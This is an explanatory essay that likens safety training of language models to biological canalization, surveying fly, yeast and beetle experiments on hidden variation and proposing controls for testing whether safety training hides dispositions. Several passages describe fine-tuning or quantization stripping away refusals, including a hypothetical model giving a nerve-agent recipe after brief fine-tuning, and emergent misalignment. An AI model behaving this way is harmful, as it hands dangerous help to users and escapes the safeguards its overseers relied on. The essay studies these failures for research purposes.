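# Canalization and hidden dispositions in safety-trained language models

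## What does it mean to say that safety training canalizes behavior?

In developmental biology, a system is canalized if its outcome varies little when its inputs or internal parts vary. For example, a fly embryo grows into a recognizable fly in warm or cool weather, despite many small genetic differences from its neighbors. Canalization interested biologists partly because it lets genetic differences with no visible effect build up in a population for generations, and an unusual stress can then make some of them visible at once.

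Safety training teaches large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests and behave well. Its effects are fairly steady in ordinary use, but further training, compression or an odd prompt sometimes brings out behavior that it seemed to have removed. On the canalization account, safety training steadies a model's visible behavior but leaves in place tendencies that a later disturbance can bring out. This is an empirical claim, but it is hard to test until someone specifies what would count for or against it.

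### Waddington's landscape

The British biologist Conrad Hal Waddington introduced the term "canalization" in 1942. He wrote that developmental reactions in organisms under natural selection bring about "one definite end-result regardless of minor variations in conditions" (quoted in *Canalization of Gene Expression in the Drosophila Blastoderm*). In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953), he wrote that development can absorb slight abnormalities of both the genotype and the environment.

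An organism's genotype is its hereditary information, and its phenotype is its observable form and behavior. Where development is canalized, many genotypes lead to the same phenotype, so an observer cannot infer the genotype from the phenotype. Cryptic variation consists of inherited differences that have a visible effect only when conditions change. Lee, Coradini and colleagues (2019) add in *Layers of Cryptic Genetic Variation Underlie a Yeast Complex Trait* that the change may be genetic as well as environmental. According to *Cryptic variation fuels plant phenotypic change through hierarchical epistasis*, these differences are most likely to accumulate where an organism has some backup, such as several genes that do the same job. Biologists call a gene or protein a capacitor if impairing it exposes cryptic variation. The standard example is Hsp90, a protein that Rutherford and Lindquist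 studied in fruit flies, as *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* recounts.

Waddington also left a picture. A ball rolls down a hillside with branching valleys, and the valley in which it ends up is the adult form. Mitteroecker and Stansfield (2021), in *A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form*, spell out the parts: the ball is one individual's development, the valley floor is its normal course, and the steepness of the walls is the strength of canalization. A small push sends the ball partway up a wall and it rolls back. A push large enough to carry it over the ridge leaves it in another valley. They turn the picture into an equation for a trait $x$ at successive times:

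$$x_{t+1} - x_t = -\theta\,(x_t - \mu) + \epsilon_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the valley floor, $\epsilon_t$ is a random push, and $\theta$ is the strength of canalization. If $\theta = 0$, the pushes add up and the trait wanders. If $\theta = 1$, each step cancels all of the previous deviation. In the continuous-time version, the variance of the trait settles at $\sigma^2/2\theta$, where $\sigma$ measures the size of the pushes. Doubling $\theta$ has the same effect on this variance as halving $\sigma^2$, so low variance alone doesn't show whether the correction is strong or the pushes are small. Mitteroecker and Stansfield found that variation in the size of the skull and face fell by half over the first five years of life. Because they had repeated measurements of the same people, they could also estimate how much of the change was a return toward each child's normal course.

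The same doubt hangs over a language model that refuses everything on a list of feeble test prompts.

### How developers make and alter a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what the function computes. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights slightly after each guess to make the correct next word or piece of a word more probable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that this stage typically accounts for most of the computation and data. The text comes largely from the internet and contains much of what people write there, including instructions for dangerous things and stories about treacherous machines. A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it is given and has no settled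 habit of helping or refusing anyone.

Safety training comes after pretraining and is usually part of broader training that also teaches the model to be useful. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes the standard version as two stages. The model first imitates curated examples of good answers, and then preference optimization makes it more likely to produce the kind of answer people prefer. The second stage usually uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and their choices guide the training. RLHF is suitable because, according to the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, many goals are easy for people to judge but hard to write down as an exact formula. Both stages make further small changes to the weights that pretraining produced. Training continues until the answers look right, and nothing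 in the procedure requires removing the source of the wrong answers.

Other people then alter the finished model, for example by fine-tuning or quantizing it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's customer conversations or an agency's documents. Narrow fine-tuning uses examples of one limited task or topic. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) calls fine-tuning standard practice and warns that organizations can undo a model's safety this way without realizing it. Quantization rounds the model's weights so they can be stored with fewer bits, which saves memory and computation. Going from sixteen bits, which can distinguish 65,536 values, to four bits, which can distinguish only sixteen, cuts the memory to about a quarter and shifts nearly every weight a little. Plain rounding involves no new examples of behavior, so it is an interesting disturbance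 to compare with fine-tuning.

### The comparison, term by term

A model's weights correspond to the genotype, since they persist between uses and shape everything the model does. Its behavior, meaning its answers to particular prompts, corresponds to the phenotype, and safety training corresponds to the buffer. Stress is a change after safety training, such as fine-tuning, quantization or an unfamiliar kind of prompt. Cryptic variation corresponds to a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur, just as a wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

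The analogy with biological canalization is imperfect in several ways. Hsp90 is one protein that acts on the products of many other genes, so a biologist can impair it without changing those genes. Safety training changes the same weights that hold the tendencies it is supposed to buffer, and fine-tuning changes them again. Fine-tuning and quantization therefore resemble mutation more than a heat wave, and only an unfamiliar prompt is a change of environment. Cryptic variation also consists of differences between members of a population, whereas a developer usually publishes a single set of weights. The variation has to come instead from many prompts, training runs with different random starts, or slightly disturbed copies of the same weights. Finally, hidden mutations accumulate when a buffer already exists, while the tendencies at issue in a language model mostly date from pretraining,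 before any safety training began.

The parallel between safety training and natural selection is stronger than these. Mitteroecker and Stansfield point out that natural selection acts on phenotypes, so it does not act on variation that has no visible effect. Similarly, safety training corrects the answers a model gives during training. A tendency that never shows up in those answers produces no error to correct, so training changes it only by accident.

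### Buffering, retention and release

The statement that safety training canalizes behavior combines three claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

Buffering means that the same range of disturbances makes a model's behavior vary less after safety training than before. An improvement in average behavior does not count as buffering. *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms* treats canalization as a fall in variance without a shift in the mean, whereas safety training shifts the mean on purpose. This shift can itself reduce variance. If a model complies with a harmful request with probability $p$, the variance of the yes-or-no outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01. Training that pushes compliance close to zero therefore shrinks the variance even if the model has become no more resistant to disturbance. A fairer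 test measures how far a disturbance of fixed size moves the model from its starting point before and after training, on a scale that does not flatten out near zero, such as the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale, a rise from 1 to 10 percent is a move of about 2.4, while a rise from 50 to 59 percent is a move of less than 0.4.

Retention means that the disposition exists before the stress. The definition of a disposition is so broad that almost any model is already disposed, in a weak sense, to write limericks about murder, since it will write them once someone has trained it to. A claim of retention is therefore substantial only if there is evidence for it apart from the behavior after the stress. Such evidence could be a trace inthe model beforehand, or the fact that the model learns the behavior from far fewer examples than a comparable model that never had it. There is some reason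 to expect retention in general. *Alignment Pretraining* cites work in which language models revert to tendencies from pretraining when developers train them further, and suggests that such early tendencies may be hard to overwrite.

Release means that the stress produces more of the behavior in a model with the disposition than in a matched control, a model that is the same except that it lacks the disposition. The rival explanation is installation, in which the stress creates a new disposition. Suppose a model with the disposition and its matched control each comply with 1 percent of harmful requests, and both then undergo the same fine-tuning. If compliance rises to 40 percent in the first model and 38 percent in the control, the fine-tuning has created nearly all of the behavior. If it rises to 40 percent and 5 percent, most of the rise is release. The stress needs a control too. Fine-tuning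 on harmful examples should be compared with an equal amount of fine-tuning on harmless ones, and rounding with random noise of the same size.

The release of hidden variation does not prove buffering, though biologists took it as proof for decades. *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis* (Richardson, Uppendahl and colleagues, 2013) is among the papers that explain why. A gene might have two versions, X1 and X2, that each hide the same number of mutations, though partly different ones. A population with X1 accumulates the mutations that X1 hides. If X2 then replaces X1, some of those mutations become visible, even though X2 is just as good a buffer. The paper's experiment used 79 pairs of yeast strains that had accumulated mutations with very little natural selection to weed them out. The members of each pair were identical except that one lacked a gene called HTZ1. Removing the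 gene changed cell shape in ways that depended on the strain, so the gene did interact with the accumulated mutations. But the strains without it were, as a group, no more varied than the strains with it.

Among genetically identical cells, removing HTZ1 increased variation on all 33 composite measures of shape that Richardson and colleagues examined. The gene buffered small fluctuations in and around the cell but gave no general protection against mutations. Stability under one kind of disturbance is therefore poor evidence of stability under another, and a language model that behaves safely under clever prompts may still behave unsafely after someone changes its weights.

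### What might be hidden

Talk of hidden dispositions in language models covers at least three things. One is dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a poison. Another is willingness to comply with harmful requests. The last is a broadly misaligned character, a general leaning toward deceit or cruelty that shows on topics with no connection to one another. (Knowledge is a disposition only in a stretched sense, but people often have it in mind when they say that safety training hides something.)

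Suppose a safety-trained model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. Someone then fine-tunes it on a hundred short exchanges in which an assistant agrees to every request, none of them about chemistry, and the model gives a correct recipe. The exchanges cannot have taught it the chemistry, so it must already have known it. It is unclear whether the model was also already willing to help, because the exchanges taught it to agree. The recipe is not evidence of bad character, since the same model may still give honest, kind advice to a user whose marriage is failing. A different model might turn vicious toward that user and still produce a useless recipe, because it never learned the chemistry.

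The difference between willingness and character matters for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad examples from one domain, such as insecure code, then behaves badly in many others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) interpret this as predictable generalization from the fine-tuning data. On that reading, fine-tuning is closer to installing the bad behavior than to releasing a disposition the model already had. In some models, the bad behavior appears only when the prompt contains cues resembling the training context, a pattern known as conditional misalignment.

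### Earlier uses of the idea

Researchers on language models seldom compare safety training with canalization, but Jeong (2026) does so in *Model Medicine*. Jeong likens weights to DNA and observable behavior to the phenotype, and groups quantization with the hardware, which runs the model much as a cell's machinery uses its genes. The evidence comes from a simulated economy in which agents built on four models traded, formed alliances and tried to survive. With Mistral 7B, the survival rate was 95 percent for agents given a citizen persona and 15 percent for those given a merchant persona. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the persona made very little difference. Jeong suggests that intensive RLHF may have given Haiku "a heavily canalized phenotype", and defines a "Canalization Rigidity Disorder" for models whose behavior is too rigid to adapt.

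Jeong offers the link to RLHF as a hypothesis, and the experiment cannot establish it because Haiku and Mistral 7B come from different companies and differ in much besides their RLHF. The experiment also included no version of Haiku from before RLHF, so it could not test buffering. The proposed disorder is about rigidity and does not require anything to be hidden.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, use Waddington's word in another sense. Grokking is a pattern in which a neural network fits its training examples early, does no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Lin and Wang briefly raised or lowered weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, at many points before the improvement, in 239,260 branched runs on three simple tasks with numbers. Early disturbances shifted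 the moment of improvement in no consistent order, and some led to solutions separated from the undisturbed one by a barrier of poor performance. Late disturbances mostly hastened or delayed the improvement in proportion to their strength, and the barriers shrank toward zero. The study did not involve safety training, but the buffering claim needs this kind of test, which applies the same disturbance at different stages and measures where the system ends up.

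Other papers describe similar ideas without using the word "canalization." *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that the layers of a language model funnel its internal states toward a set of attracting basins, much like Waddington's valleys, but the stability it describes is that of coherent text and has no particular connection with good conduct. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also draws on developmental biology, but it uses the mathematician René Thom's theory of how form arises. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake et al., 2025) is closest in substance. It finds that current alignment techniques capture a useful part of what the pretrained model could already do and do not extend it. If that is right, safety training mainly selects among existing behaviors, which makes it more plausible that the model retains the unselected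 ones. However, the finding concerns helpful answers and leaves open what happens to harmful ones.

Most of the experiments that bear on the three claims were designed to answer other questions, such as whether a customer can break a model by fine-tuning it or how much safety a model loses when it is compressed. Those questions don't require a second model that lacks the disposition, so the experiments often omit this matched control, which is needed to tell whether an intervention released an existing disposition or installed a new one.

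## What did experiments on hidden variation in living things show?

The best-known experiments on hidden variation in animals also lacked important controls, and biologists have argued for decades about what those experiments proved. The arguments led to better experiments, whose controls apply fairly well to language models.

### Waddington's heated flies

A fruit fly's wing has two short crossveins that join the long veins. In his 1953 experiment, Waddington kept pupae (flies changing from larvae into adults) from a wild Edinburgh strain at 40 °C for four hours. Some emerged as adults with a gap in the rear crossvein or without that vein, and he classed all of these as crossveinless. No fly of this strain had the defect without the heat.

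In the first heated generation, 747 of 2,213 flies, or 34 percent, were crossveinless. Waddington then kept two lines and heated the pupae of both in every generation. He bred the upward line only from crossveinless flies and the downward line only from flies with normal veins. By generation 16, 85 percent of the upward line and 7 percent of the downward line were crossveinless, and from generation 18 the upward line stayed above 96 percent. Part of the rise came from a change in the timing of the heat. From generation 5 he heated only pupae aged 21 to 23 hours, the most sensitive age, and the proportion of crossveinless flies jumped in both lines at once. The downward line climbed back to 27 percent by generation 21, which he found hard to explain.

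Upward-line pupae that Waddington left unheated all grew into flies with normal veins for 13 generations. A few crossveinless flies appeared in generation 14, and by generation 16 they made up 1 to 2 percent. Waddington bred from these and obtained four lines in which 67 to 95 percent of flies were crossveinless at 25 °C with no heat shock, and nearly all were at 18 °C. He used the term genetic assimilation for the process by which a trait that at first appears only in an unusual environment becomes hereditary and appears without it.

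Waddington argued that the original flies already differed in genes that affected their response to heat, and that selection brought the relevant versions together. He didn't think the flies had inherited an effect of heat on their parents, although it looks that way. The response to selection began immediately, so some of the differences must have been there from the start. His crosses also traced the trait to several genes on more than one chromosome. If heat had created all the relevant versions, many new mutations would have had to arise within a few generations, each in a fair number of flies at once. This is a good argument, but Waddington couldn't read the flies' DNA to check it.

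Repeating the selection in an inbred line can test whether selection works on existing genetic differences. Members of such a line are almost identical genetically after many generations of mating between relatives, so selection should achieve very little there if it depends on those differences. Waddington's 1953 paper does not report this control, but Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, ran it with another effect of heat, extra wing veins. They used four inbred lines and a mixed population made by crossing them. In the mixed population, extra veins appeared without heat from the eighth generation onward. One inbred line, D208, never assimilated the trait, and two others died out after three generations of heat shocks. The fourth, D907, did assimilate it, but it was less inbred than it should have been,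 with 3.9 times as much genetic variation as D208. This was partly because a large flipped segment of one chromosome had kept two versions of that region from mixing.

The control came out as Waddington would have expected, though the clean negative result comes from a single line of flies. Another result fits his account less well. Sabarís and colleagues also selected for extra veins in flies that they never heated, and the trait spread in those flies too, both in the mixed population and in D907. Some of the variants must have had visible effects at normal temperatures, so they were not fully hidden, and selection could work without heat.

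### A worked example with a threshold

Waddington suggested that the Edinburgh flies carried genes for the defect, but never enough of them in one fly to "overtop some crucial threshold". An invented example shows how this could work with a buffer.

Suppose there are 20 places in the genome where a fly may carry a variant that weakens the crossvein. Each fly carries each variant with probability 0.2, independently of the others. A variant adds 2 points to the fly's score at full strength, but a working buffer halves this to 1 point. The vein is missing if the score reaches 12. For a fly with $n$ variants, the score is

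$$L = b\,n, \qquad b = 1 \text{ with the buffer}, \quad b = 2 \text{ without it.}$$

The average fly has four variants and scores 4 with the buffer or 8 without it, so its wings are normal either way. With the buffer, a fly needs 12 variants to lose the vein, and only about one in 10,000 has that many. When the buffer fails, six variants are enough, and the defect appears in 20 percent of the population even though no gene has changed.

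Now suppose a breeder keeps choosing the affected flies as parents until each variant is present with probability 0.6. Without the buffer, 99.8 percent of flies lack the vein. Even with the buffer working perfectly, 60 percent lack it, because that many flies now have 12 or more variants. Waddington's flies showed roughly this pattern.

But the same numbers can arise without any buffer. If every variant always adds 1 point and heat lowers the threshold from 12 to 6, exactly the same flies lose the vein. *Evolution of genetic assimilation* describes crossveinless this way, with heat reducing how much of some activating factor a fly needs to show the trait, and selection raising the average amount that flies produce. The versions differ in the variance of the underlying score, which quadruples from 3.2 to 12.8 when a buffer fails but stays at 3.2 when heat lowers the threshold. A biologist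 who sees only whether the vein is there cannot tell the two versions apart. Gibson and Dworkin likewise suggest that threshold effects may help to hide cryptic variation in nature.

### Hsp90 in flies, plants and yeast

Waddington inferred that flies had a buffer but couldn't say what it was. Rutherford and Lindquist proposed a candidate in *Hsp90 as a capacitor for morphological evolution* (1998). Hsp90 is a chaperone, a protein that helps other proteins fold into their working shapes. Many of those proteins control development. Heat and other stresses damage proteins across the cell, which increases the demand for Hsp90. A severe stress might leave too little Hsp90 for the proteins that control development.

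Rutherford and Lindquist studied flies with one faulty copy of the Hsp90 gene, which have about half the normal amount of the protein. A small proportion had deformed eyes, wings or legs. Siegal and Masel (2012) point out in *Hsp90 depletion goes wild* that the deformities differed between strains. This suggests that each strain had its own hidden variants, because low Hsp90 alone should have caused similar deformities in all of them.

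*Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change* describes how one of these deformities became hereditary. The experimenters started with a single male with a deformed eye, whose parents were a fly with the faulty gene and a fly from a related laboratory strain. They mated him to three or four siblings. By the fourth generation there were enough affected flies to start six lines, three selected for deformed eyes and three for normal ones. The deformity became more common in the lines selected for it. By generation 15, no fly in any of the six lines carried the faulty Hsp90 gene. The deformity had persisted without the faulty gene that first exposed it, just as Waddington's missing veins had persisted without the heat.

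Researchers soon extended the work to other species. In *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that geneticists often use, reducing Hsp90 also brought out a range of unusual forms. But *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* (Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) identifies a weakness in the studies of inbred plant lines. The odd forms typical of each line when Hsp90 was reduced also appeared in untreated plants of that line, though less often and in milder form. Hsp90 may therefore have been suppressing accidental differences among nearly identical plants rather than genetic differences between lines.

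The yeast evidence is better in one respect, because some of the hidden variants have been mapped. Siegal and Masel report that Jarosz and Lindquist mapped several variants that caused new traits when Hsp90 was impaired. This mapping shows that the variants are real and existed in yeast populations before Hsp90 was impaired, but it doesn't show that Hsp90 mainly hides variants. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues cite a yeast study in which Hsp90 hid the effects of genetic differences about as often as it made them visible.

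### Beetles with small eyes

Most deformities that appear when an animal has too little Hsp90 are harmful, and for a long time nobody could link one to both a gene and an advantage. Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025) did so in the red flour beetle, in *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*.

Sayed and colleagues started from a varied population of beetles whose ancestors came from Croatia in 2010. In one experiment, they injected male pupae with RNA that temporarily reduces the activity of the main Hsp90 gene, then mated the adults to untreated females. Many of the offspring had malformed legs, which proved not to be hereditary. When the researchers mated such offspring in pairs, 32 of 757 grandchildren had small eyes, a trait nobody had seen in this population. The small-eyed beetles all came from two of the 15 pairs and made up 25.5 and 29.4 percent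 of those two families, close to the one quarter expected for a recessive variant, which has an effect only when inherited from both parents.

In another experiment, the researchers fed beetle larvae a drug that blocks the Hsp90 protein. At the higher dose, 39 of 764 offspring had small eyes, and at the lower dose one of 226 did. The researchers repeated the higher dose twice, and small eyes appeared a generation later, in 12 of 1,905 beetles and 7 of 712. The eyes of affected adults were 44 percent of normal size and had about a quarter of the usual number of light-sensing units.

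When Sayed and colleagues crossed small-eyed beetles from the RNA experiment with small-eyed beetles from the drug experiment, all the offspring had small eyes. The two treatments had therefore exposed variants of the same gene. After 51 generations, the team sequenced pooled DNA from small-eyed and normal-eyed beetles, and the differences in both lines pointed to the same short region of one chromosome. The region contained twelve genes, including *atonal*, which flies need to form light-sensing cells. When the team reduced the activity of *atonal* in ordinary larvae, 41 to 74 percent of them had small eyes as adults. Reducing the activity of the Hsp90 gene by about half lowered *atonal* activity by about 70 percent. The team found no change in the protein that *atonal* encodes, so they suspect a variant in nearby DNA that controls the gene, but they have not identified it.

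Under constant light, small-eyed pairs averaged 24.3 offspring and their normal-eyed siblings averaged 18.3. Under a normal cycle of light and dark, the averages were 21.0 and 20.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A previously hidden variant can therefore be useful in a particular environment.

It is harder to say why the variant was hidden. Nearly all beetles in the small-eyed lines have small eyes, even though their Hsp90 levels are normal. If Hsp90 only hid the variant's effect, the eyes should have returned to normal when Hsp90 did. In the worked example, the trait persisted after Hsp90 returned to normal because selection had accumulated many variants, but here a single gene seems to account for most of the effect. Sayed and colleagues suggest that the loss of Hsp90 left lasting chemical changes in how the DNA was packaged. They support this with an experiment in which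 they fed small-eyed beetles drugs that alter the packaging, and up to a third of the offspring had normal eyes.

The trait may also have been hidden without any buffer, because the variant behind it was recessive and rare. If 1 percent of the copies of a gene in a randomly mating population are of the recessive kind, only one beetle in 10,000 inherits two of them. Mating relatives in single pairs makes inheriting two copies more likely, whether or not Hsp90 has been disrupted. Sayed and colleagues had untreated comparison groups, but the trait appeared in only two of 15 treated families, so a convincing comparison needs many families. The case for Hsp90 is somewhat stronger because the trait also appeared in all three drug experiments.

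### Exposure without a broken buffer

Hermisson and Wagner raised a more general difficulty in *The population genetic theory of hidden variation and genetic robustness* (2004). They showed mathematically that a new environment or a major mutation will tend to expose hidden variation even if the organism has no evolved buffering. Under the old conditions, natural selection keeps variants with large effects rare, while variants with little or no effect can become common by chance. When conditions change, some of these common variants begin to have larger effects.

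If organisms have one copy of each gene and inherit the variants independently, the genetic variance of a trait is

$$V = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,a_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of the population with variant $i$ and $a_i$ is the size of the variant's effect. Take just two variants, A and B. In the old environment A has an effect of 1 and B has none, so selection keeps A down to 1 percent of the population while B drifts up to 50 percent. The variance is $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$. In the new environment the effects are the other way around. A no longer matters, B has an effect of 1, and the variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

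The variance has risen 25-fold, although the organism is no more sensitive to mutation than before. In each environment, one of the two variants has an effect of 1 and the other has none, so a new mutation at either place, chosen at random, is equally likely to matter in both environments. The variance rose because the variant that matters now is more common in the population than the one that mattered before. A biologist who saw only the rise might well conclude that some buffer had failed.

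Waddington's experiments still show that stress exposed hidden variation in his flies, but this objection undermines the inference that something had been holding their development steady.

### Yeast that selection had not filtered

Hermisson and Wagner's argument is a reason to study mutations that selection has had little chance to act on. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues did this with 94 lines of yeast descended from one strain. Over about 2,000 generations, each line had been restarted 100 times from a single randomly chosen colony, so mutations that slowed growth had a good chance of surviving. Each line had accumulated about four single-letter changes in its DNA and some changes in repetitive stretches.

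The team grew every line with and without a low dose of a drug that blocks Hsp90, photographed large numbers of cells, and reduced 132 measurements of cell shape to 29 composite ones. They also separated differences between lines from differences among the cells of one line, which the plant studies had not done. Blocking Hsp90 made the lines significantly more alike on seven of the 29 measures and significantly more different on none. If Hsp90 hid the effects of new mutations, blocking it should have made the lines more different. On balance, Hsp90 was instead making the effects of these mutations larger. Biologists call a gene or protein that does this a potentiator.

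The drug moved some lines up a given scale and others down, and changed their ranking far more than their spread, so most of its effect was neither buffering nor the opposite.

Next the team ran the same test on four collections of yeast from breweries and natural environments, where selection had plenty of time to act. Blocking Hsp90 tended to increase the differences between these strains, as earlier studies had found. The team also tested 78 offspring of a cross between two very different strains. Selection had acted on the parents' variants but never on these combinations of them, and blocking Hsp90 again tended to reduce the differences, this time among the offspring.

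Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues conclude that selection creates a false impression of buffering. Suppose that, of every 100 new mutations, Hsp90 hides the effects of 30 and is necessary for the effects of the other 70. Under normal conditions, selection can act only on the 70. If it removes 60 of them, the surviving population has 30 hidden variants and 10 visible ones. Blocking Hsp90 now exposes 30 effects and abolishes 10, so variation increases, even though Hsp90 reveals the effects of more than twice as many new mutations as it hides.

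The team also checked whether the drug changed the cells' shape by blocking Hsp90, since a sick cell might change shape for other reasons. A chemically unrelated drug that also blocks Hsp90 had almost the same effects on the lines, with a typical correlation of 0.95. Giving the cells less time to grow had less similar effects, with a correlation of 0.76.

These results come from one organism and one kind of trait, and they describe an average tendency. They do not rule out that Hsp90 hides particular variants, and Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues agree that hidden variation is common in nature. Schell, Mullis and Ehrenreich (2016), in *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map*, propose calling Hsp90 a "global modifier" instead of a buffer, since it changes the effects of many variants in different directions. Their description fits the evidence from unselected yeast better. It also means that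 inhibiting Hsp90, the protein that made the idea of a capacitor famous, can release hidden variation without Hsp90 being a general buffer.

### Were the variants there at all?

In 2010, Specchia and colleagues questioned the view, shared by the researchers discussed so far, that the variants existed before the stress. They studied transposons, stretches of DNA that can insert themselves at new places in the genome and sometimes break a gene. In the fly cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, small RNA molecules normally help suppress transposons. They found that this defense depends on Hsp90. When Hsp90 is defective, transposons can move, and the next generation may inherit new mutations.

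*The “Special” crystal-Stellate System in Drosophila melanogaster Reveals Mechanisms Underlying piRNA Pathway-Mediated Canalization* describes the key case. Among flies with a defective Hsp90 gene, the team picked one whose abnormality resembled that of a known mutant called *Scutoid*. A transposon had landed in that fly's *noc* gene. The abnormality came from this new mutation, caused by the stress of defective Hsp90, and not from an old variant that Hsp90 had been hiding.

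Piacentini, Fanti and colleagues (2014), in *Transposons, environmental changes, and heritable induced phenotypic variability*, extend the idea to Waddington's experiment. Heat disturbs a pupa's development and produces an abnormal wing, which is not inherited. The heat also makes transposons move, and occasionally one breaks a gene in a way that produces the same abnormality. A breeder who keeps choosing flies with abnormal wings will eventually select that mutation, and the trait will then appear without heat. Members of the same group later tested this. According to Genes to Genomes, a Genetics Society of America site, they heated flies, selected for four abnormal traits until these were stable without heat, and sequenced the genes responsible. Two of the genes had lost a piece of DNA and two contained a transposon. None of the four mutations was in the parent flies' genomes.

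Siegal and Masel reply that Rutherford and Lindquist's flies had lost about half of their Hsp90, while freeing transposons seems to require a much larger loss. One piece of evidence comes from *piwi*, a gene in the same defense against transposons. In a strain prone to outgrowths on the eye, mothers with only one working copy of *piwi* had more offspring with outgrowths, as did mothers with only one working copy of the Hsp90 gene. But the *piwi* mothers showed no increase in transposon activity, so halving this defense can apparently bring out an abnormality without freeing transposons. Siegal and Masel add that a severe loss of Hsp90 in yeast also causes cells to gain or lose whole chromosomes. This is another way a strong stress can create new differences, where a milder one would only reveal existing ones.

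Later experiments mostly support the reply. Sabarís and colleagues looked for new transposon insertions in the flies they had heated and selected. None had reached a frequency above 50 percent, and the few above 10 percent were not in or near genes that could explain the veins. A transposon in the gene *Cad96Ca* did matter, but it was already in the starting population and became more common under selection. In the beetles, separate experiments with different treatments led to the same chromosomal region. New insertions would be very unlikely to land there each time, whereas a single variant already in the population would explain the repetition.

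I would not call the transposon objection refuted, though.

The objection still holds for individual cases. The *noc* mutation was new, and so were the four that appeared in the heated flies. Stress can reveal old variants or create new ones, depending on its kind and strength, and only examining the DNA can show which happened for a given trait.

### The controls that the disputes produced

The first control is to compare variation with and without the supposed buffer in the same set of genotypes. Dworkin (2005), in *Canalization, Cryptic Variation, and Developmental Buffering*, sets out what this takes. Canalization belongs to a genotype, so a researcher needs several unrelated genotypes and several individuals of each. Measuring a thousand flies from two lines still gives a sample of only two. The versions with and without the buffer must also be alike in the rest of their genes, or some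 other gene may be causing the difference. For each line $j$, one of Dworkin's measures is the distance its average moves between environments $E_1$ and $E_2$:

$$C_j = |\mu_{j,E_1} - \mu_{j,E_2}|$$

A small $C_j$ means that the line is well canalized against that change. Dworkin's other measure is how much the variation among genetically identical individuals changes, and he recommends using both because they may give different results. For language models, this means comparing behavior before and after safety training in several independently trained models.

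Researchers also need to show that the variant existed before the stress. Biologists can sequence the founding population, repeat the selection in an inbred line, or check whether the same variant recurs in independent experiments. A language model has no founding population to sequence, so researchers must rely on traces in the model before fine-tuning and on matched controls.

The remaining control is to test variants that selection has not filtered. Safety training is also a filter, because it corrects a model's answers to the prompts developers happen to use. Models trained on those prompts may agree on them and differ widely on others, for the reason Hermisson and Wagner gave, even if none of the models has a mechanism that keeps its behavior steady. Small random changes to the weights make a fairer test of buffering. They are closer to the mutations in Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues'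 yeast, because nobody has selected them for their effects.

### One network is not a population

Cryptic variation is a property of populations. In the worked example, it was the difference between flies with two, four and seven variants. A single fly with six variants has a hidden disposition to lose its crossvein, but neither that fly nor a thousand clones of it would have cryptic variation. A finished language model is like that fly. Fine-tuning can release a disposition to misbehave, which shifts the model's average behavior. But one model has no spread between genotypes that could grow or shrink, so cryptic variation in the biologist's sense requires many models.

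The idea of buffering applies better to a single network, because a researcher can disturb one network repeatedly. In *Gene network robustness as a multivariate character*, Le Rouzic (2022) did this with simulated gene networks, each defined by a table of numbers for how strongly each gene raises or lowers the activity of the others. He altered either the genes' activity or the numbers in the table, early or late in the simulated development, and measured how much the results varied. This gave four measures of robustness, and a fifth recorded whether the network's activity settled. Networks that resisted one kind of disturbance tended to resist the others, but the correlation was imperfect, and selection could change some kinds of resistance separately. Researchers who claim that a language model is buffered should therefore specify which kinds of disturbance it resists.

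Models trained from different random initializations are most like a population of separate strains, and copies of one model with random noise added to their weights resemble the yeast lines that had accumulated mutations. Testing one model on many prompts is like observing one genotype in many environments, so a large set of prompts doesn't provide a population in this sense.

Genetic assimilation has no close counterpart in fine-tuning. Waddington's trait came to appear without heat because mating, over many generations, combined variants from different flies in their descendants. Fine-tuning directly changes the weights of one model, and the new behavior persists because of that change, so its persistence is not evidence that anything was hidden.

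The heat also contained no information about crossveins. Waddington noted that the same treatment produced flies with other defects, such as miniature wings, and he thought selecting for one of those would have worked just as well. The form of each defect had to come from the fly. Harmful fine-tuning examples, by contrast, often demonstrate the behavior that later appears. The behavior may therefore come from the examples, and a researcher has to rule that out before calling it release.

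## How could safety training suppress a behavior without removing its source?

Researchers have used access to language models' weights to find out what safety training changes and what it leaves alone. They can read every number in a model, change some of them and run the model again. Biologists have less access to a developing fly, because they can disable a gene but cannot follow everything that happens inside the fly.

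### The first words of a reply

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

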